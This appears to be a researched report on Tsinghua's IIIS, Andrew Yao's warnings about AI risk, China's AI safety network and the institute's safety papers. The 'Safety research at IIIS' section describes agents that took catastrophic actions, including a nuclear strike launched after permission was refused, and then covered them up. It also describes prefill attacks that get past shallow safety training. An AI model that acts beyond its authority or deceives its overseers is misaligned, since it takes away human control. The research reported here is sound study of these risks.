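Deans in Chinese universities share the running of their schools with a Party secretary. At Tianjin University of Science and Technology's AI school, the dean handles planning, recruitment, international exchanges and work with industry, according to the university's *Leadership*. The Party secretary handles Party organisation, ideological work, the political education of staff and confidentiality. Central South University's *Leadership Team* lists a dean who is also in charge of finance. A university's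 Party committee ranks above both deans and school Party secretaries. China's Higher Education Law makes the president of a public university responsible for running it under that committee's leadership.

Yao says Tsinghua promised him a free hand, so he probably has more freedom than most deans. But he still needs the university for large decisions. A Tsinghua vice-president announced the AI Class in 2019, and the university's president presented Duan with a new chair that year.

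On 23 October 2023, Party members at IIIS elected a five-member committee to lead them, by secret ballot and with more candidates than places. The committee kept Ma Xiongfeng, a quantum physicist, as secretary. It also included Lü Xiamin, who ran the institute's office, so Party work and ordinary administration overlap. Party officials from the computer science department attended IIIS student meetings in 2019 and 2023, so IIIS's Party branch may have come under that department, even though the institute has its own dean.

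Ma is probably also a vice-dean. Tsinghua CQI's *Faculty*, an undated staff list, lists one professor as both Party secretary and vice-dean, and Ma is the only person known to fit that description. It is unclear whether IIIS has any other vice-deans. Amy Yuexuan Wang was the deputy dean when the institute launched in 2011.

Yao turns 80 on 24 December 2026. In August, his CV on the institute's website still listed him as dean of both IIIS and the College of AI, and Tsinghua does not appear to have announced a successor for either post. He is still active in public. China Newsweek reported that he appeared at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 18 July with Gilles Brassard, a founder of quantum cryptography and a winner of the 2025 Turing Award. Yao also chairs the conference's academic meeting, which was held for the first time this year.

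Duan would be an obvious internal candidate to succeed Yao. The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him a member in November 2023, and he has worked with the institute since it opened, though he is a physicist and much of its teaching is in computing. Replacing Yao would be more complicated than replacing an ordinary dean, because he has also headed the city institutes in Xi'an and Shanghai.

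## How did the institute come to work on AI and AI safety?

Yao did not mention AI when he launched IIIS in January 2011. The institute now has an AI Center alongside its quantum centre, and Yao also heads a separate College of AI. Tsinghua now presents AI as part of the institute's work since it opened, and says the institute leads the world in the theory of AI algorithms. The university does not say when the AI Center opened.

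The centre's researchers study self-driving cars, language processing, computational biology and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They also work on two subjects that grew out of theory, secure computation and computational economics. Secure computation began with a puzzle Yao posed in 1982 about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Later versions of the method could let hospitals train a model on their combined records without showing each other the data. Computational economics relies on game theory, which Yao had used in his minmax principle.

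The other subjects depend more on experiments and large amounts of data, so IIIS needed people with different training. Wu Yi, for example, came from OpenAI. Tsinghua lists the centre's subjects but not its research groups, so it is hard to tell how many of the institute's teachers work on machine learning or robotics.

### A college alongside the institute

Tsinghua created the College of AI in April 2024, five years after Yao started the undergraduate AI Class. The university divides the college's research into "AI core" and "AI+". The core covers theory, efficient algorithms, computing platforms, robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and computers based on light or quantum physics. "AI+" covers the use of AI in fields such as medicine, manufacturing and energy. It also includes "AI security governance", where "security" probably also means safety, since Chinese has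 one word for both. AI safety theory is one of five subjects the college plans to study in more depth.

Tsinghua does not appear to have published a rule for dividing work between the college and IIIS. IIIS has kept the Yao Class, including its AI track. The college may be aimed mainly at graduate students, since it lets students rotate among research groups before they choose a direction, as doctoral students commonly do. The research overlaps a good deal. Both work on algorithms, and the college is also interested in quantum computers, a field IIIS covers in its own quantum centre.

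IIIS and the college share staff as well as a dean. Xu Wei, a computer scientist at IIIS, listed IIIS, the college and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute as his affiliations on *Nuclear Deployed* (2025), a paper he wrote with Rongwu Xu, Xiaojian Li and Shuo Chen on the dangers of AI agents. IIIS also reports the college's events on its website. In practice, the college looks more like an extension of IIIS than a rival.

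### Why Yao thinks AI is dangerous

Yao's argument starts from his own field. In July 2025 he told Jin that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (*AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Jin, 2025). With the randomised method for comparing two files, for example, the chance of error stays below a known limit whatever the files contain. Nobody can prove anything comparable about a large language model. Its developers can test it on many requests, but it may behave differently on the next one.

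The lack of a proof is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't by itself imply a catastrophe. Doctors use medicines without proof that they are safe, relying on trials and on being able to withdraw a drug that does harm. The argument also depends on the premise that people might be unable to withdraw an AI system. Yao supplied this premise by pointing out that several experts expect AI to become smarter than humans, and therefore hard to control, once it reaches general intelligence. He thought this stage was coming faster than people had anticipated.

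A year earlier he had put the point much more strongly, and in his own name, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech, in which Yao compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. He thought this could happen because of the nature of the machines or because people used them maliciously.

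He was much more optimistic in 2019, when he was confident that people were intelligent enough to control the technology. But he told Jin that people everywhere could still enjoy better lives if governments and developers managed safety well.

Yao made his most detailed demands in *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, an article he published in *Science* in May 2024 with the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and others. They feared large-scale misuse of AI and an irreversible loss of human control over systems that act on their own. They wanted big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also asked governments to prepare rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain levels of ability, and to make developers show that their systems are safe.

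### The dialogues with foreign scientists

Yao helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023, with Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, who heads a different AI institute at Tsinghua. Scientists and policy experts have since met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and those who agree sign a joint statement.

At Oxford the signatories treated loss of control mainly as a future danger. By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 they thought some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference, they asked developers for assurance that their most advanced systems were safe, and asked for limits on AI behaviour that every country could verify. They also called for investment in systems that are safe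 by design. Concordia is a Beijing-based AI safety organisation whose chief executive also signed the statement.

The meeting in London in 2026 was more about what people might do with AI. Yao and Zhang both signed its declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories expected that groups with little technical skill would have, within a year, some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They thought similar dangers from biology would soon follow. They called on states to recognise the shared threat and coordinate to prevent it by protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on advanced models and getting better at testing them.

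Yao and Zhang signed as scientists, and their signatures do not commit Tsinghua to fund safety research or China to adopt a rule. A seminar at the College of AI in March 2026 created no such commitments either. Yao and colleagues discussed safety there with a delegation from the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, and Tsinghua University reported an exchange of views but no joint project.

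The dialogues may still have some influence, because Yao has access to powerful people. Just before the 2025 conference, he and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and one of the best-known critics of AI, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Chen spoke of coordinating development with safety. The official account does not record which dangers they discussed.

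### China's safety network

In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an event during an AI summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao founded, co-hosted the event. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists eight founding members, including Qi Zhi, Tsinghua, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In his keynote speech, Yao talked about the growth of technical safety teams in China.

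IIIS has a direct link to the network through Xu Wei. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names him as one of the network's leaders, along with Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council. Concordia described Xu as a vice-dean of IIIS in early 2025, so Ma Xiongfeng was probably not the only vice-dean. CnAISDA has a Tsinghua address and telephone number.

Its founders published six proposals. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, safety institutes to share what they learn, and joint action against terrorists and criminals who use AI. They also wanted scientists and governments to agree on "red lines", and urged countries to spend more on safety research. In the English text, they called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text is vaguer and mentions only early warning about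 such systems. The name also differs between the two languages, with safety first in English and development first in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suspect that the founders chose the order to suit each audience.

The proposals do not require any member to test a model or publish a result. The closest thing to a requirement came in July 2025, when CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference. There, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated member, and an industry alliance updated the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024. Companies promise, among other things, to maintain safety teams, test their models and be transparent about them. Concordia AI counted five new companies, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek, an original signatory, was missing from the second round.

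The companies have published very little testing since. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results out by the day of release. These figures show how little outsiders can check, but they don't directly measure broken promises, because many of the models came out before the companies promised anything and companies may test in private.

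CnAISDA could hardly do the checking itself. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The AI Frontiers article repeats the point, but it isn't separate confirmation because it has the same authors. Several members do test models, notably the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which worked with Concordia to assess 18 advanced models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but they could have done this without the network.

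### Safety research at IIIS

*Nuclear Deployed* is the clearest example of safety research from IIIS. Xu and his co-authors asked whether an AI agent, a language model that makes decisions and acts on them, would do something catastrophic without anyone telling it to. They suspected the danger could come from a conflict between developers' aims of making models helpful, harmless and honest. An agent trying hard to complete its mission might decide that success was worth the harm.

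The researchers put AI agents in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics, where a catastrophic action was available, and recorded what each agent chose and whether it was honest about it afterwards. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 leading models. Many models chose the catastrophic action and then tried to cover it up. In one example, an agent launched a nuclear strike after the researchers had withdrawn its authority to act alone and refused its request for permission. Models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous and more deceptive.

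The nuclear example is the most worrying, because people usually assume they can keep an agent safe by making it ask permission first. But the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out a conflict, so we cannot infer from the results how often an agent would do this in real use. A model may also treat an imaginary war as a game. The finding about reasoning is suggestive, but the 12 models differ in many other ways, including how their developers trained them. All of them date from early 2025 or before, and current models reason much better, so the experiment is worth repeating. Xu and colleagues published the paper in July 2025 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a major outlet for research on language models.

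IIIS has also hired a specialist, Kaifeng Lyu. Tsinghua University's *Kaifeng Lyu* describes him as an assistant professor who works on machine learning theory and AI safety. He earned his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua, finished a doctorate at Princeton in 2024 and held a fellowship at Berkeley before returning. His two best-known safety papers date from 2024, before he joined IIIS, so they are better evidence of the expertise the institute was hiring than of the research it has produced.

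Both papers are relevant to fine-tuning, in which a company trains a finished model further on the company's own data. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even if the new data are harmless. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-Tuning*, Lyu and five colleagues found a simple way to limit the damage. Developers often give a model a standing instruction to behave safely. The model stayed safer if developers left this instruction out during fine-tuning and put it back when people used the model.

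In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Xiangyu Qi, Lyu and six others offered an explanation for this fragility. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. The model learns to open with a refusal, but if an attacker can make it open with something like "Sure, here is how", it will often go on to give the harmful answer. The researchers made a model more robust by training it on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. The paper won an award at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Other researchers have built on this work. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing ways to keep models safe during fine-tuning, cites both papers, and *AsFT* (2025), which proposes one such method, cites the second.

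All this is little compared with what other Chinese groups do. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, and 11 key research groups. The July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026 alone and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The Shanghai AI Laboratory was involved in about one paper in ten, which would be five or six that month.

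EconoTimes gives no figure for IIIS. *Nuclear Deployed* is unlikely to be the institute's only relevant work, since Wu Yi's group and others may have published more. Still, IIIS seems to matter to Chinese AI safety mainly because of Yao's reputation and contacts. In October 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) listed five Chinese institutions doing work similar to that of a national AI safety institute. They included the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xue Lan's governance institute at Tsinghua, but not IIIS.

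If IIIS wants to do more safety work, it has the advantage of being an established institution that can offer posts, students and a famous name. The essayist Nick Corvino has argued that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs, which pushes the work into such institutions.

### Diplomacy or real concern?

Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and concluded that the scientists behind CnAISDA seem truly worried about catastrophe. They thought the Party probably supported the network mainly to take part in international discussions. An official of China's main economic planning body confirmed in July 2025 that the network had government support, but that doesn't establish the motive.

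The dates support the view that Yao means what he says. He signed the Oxford statement in October 2023 and gave his speech about elimination in Shanghai on 4 July 2024. Later that month, Party leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, which was the Party's most prominent endorsement of the subject up to then. The subject was not forbidden before that, since the science ministry had asked for human control of AI in a 2021 document. But Yao went much further than officials did, and he did so at a government-backed conference.

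Official language has since moved closer to his. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI and spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges". In November 2026, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. Some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. Qiushi did not recommend slowing down.

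The government is still wary of restraint when the idea comes from abroad. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when the head of the American company Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". Even apparent caution can have other motives. When Chinese media discussed limits on foreign access to the country's open models, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* could not tell whether Beijing was worried about alignment or losing its technology.

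Yao cannot decide any of that, but he has much more say over the College of AI, which Tsinghua founded to achieve breakthroughs in the technology he warns about. In their Science article, he and his co-authors asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Tsinghua has not said what share of the college's research budget goes to safety.
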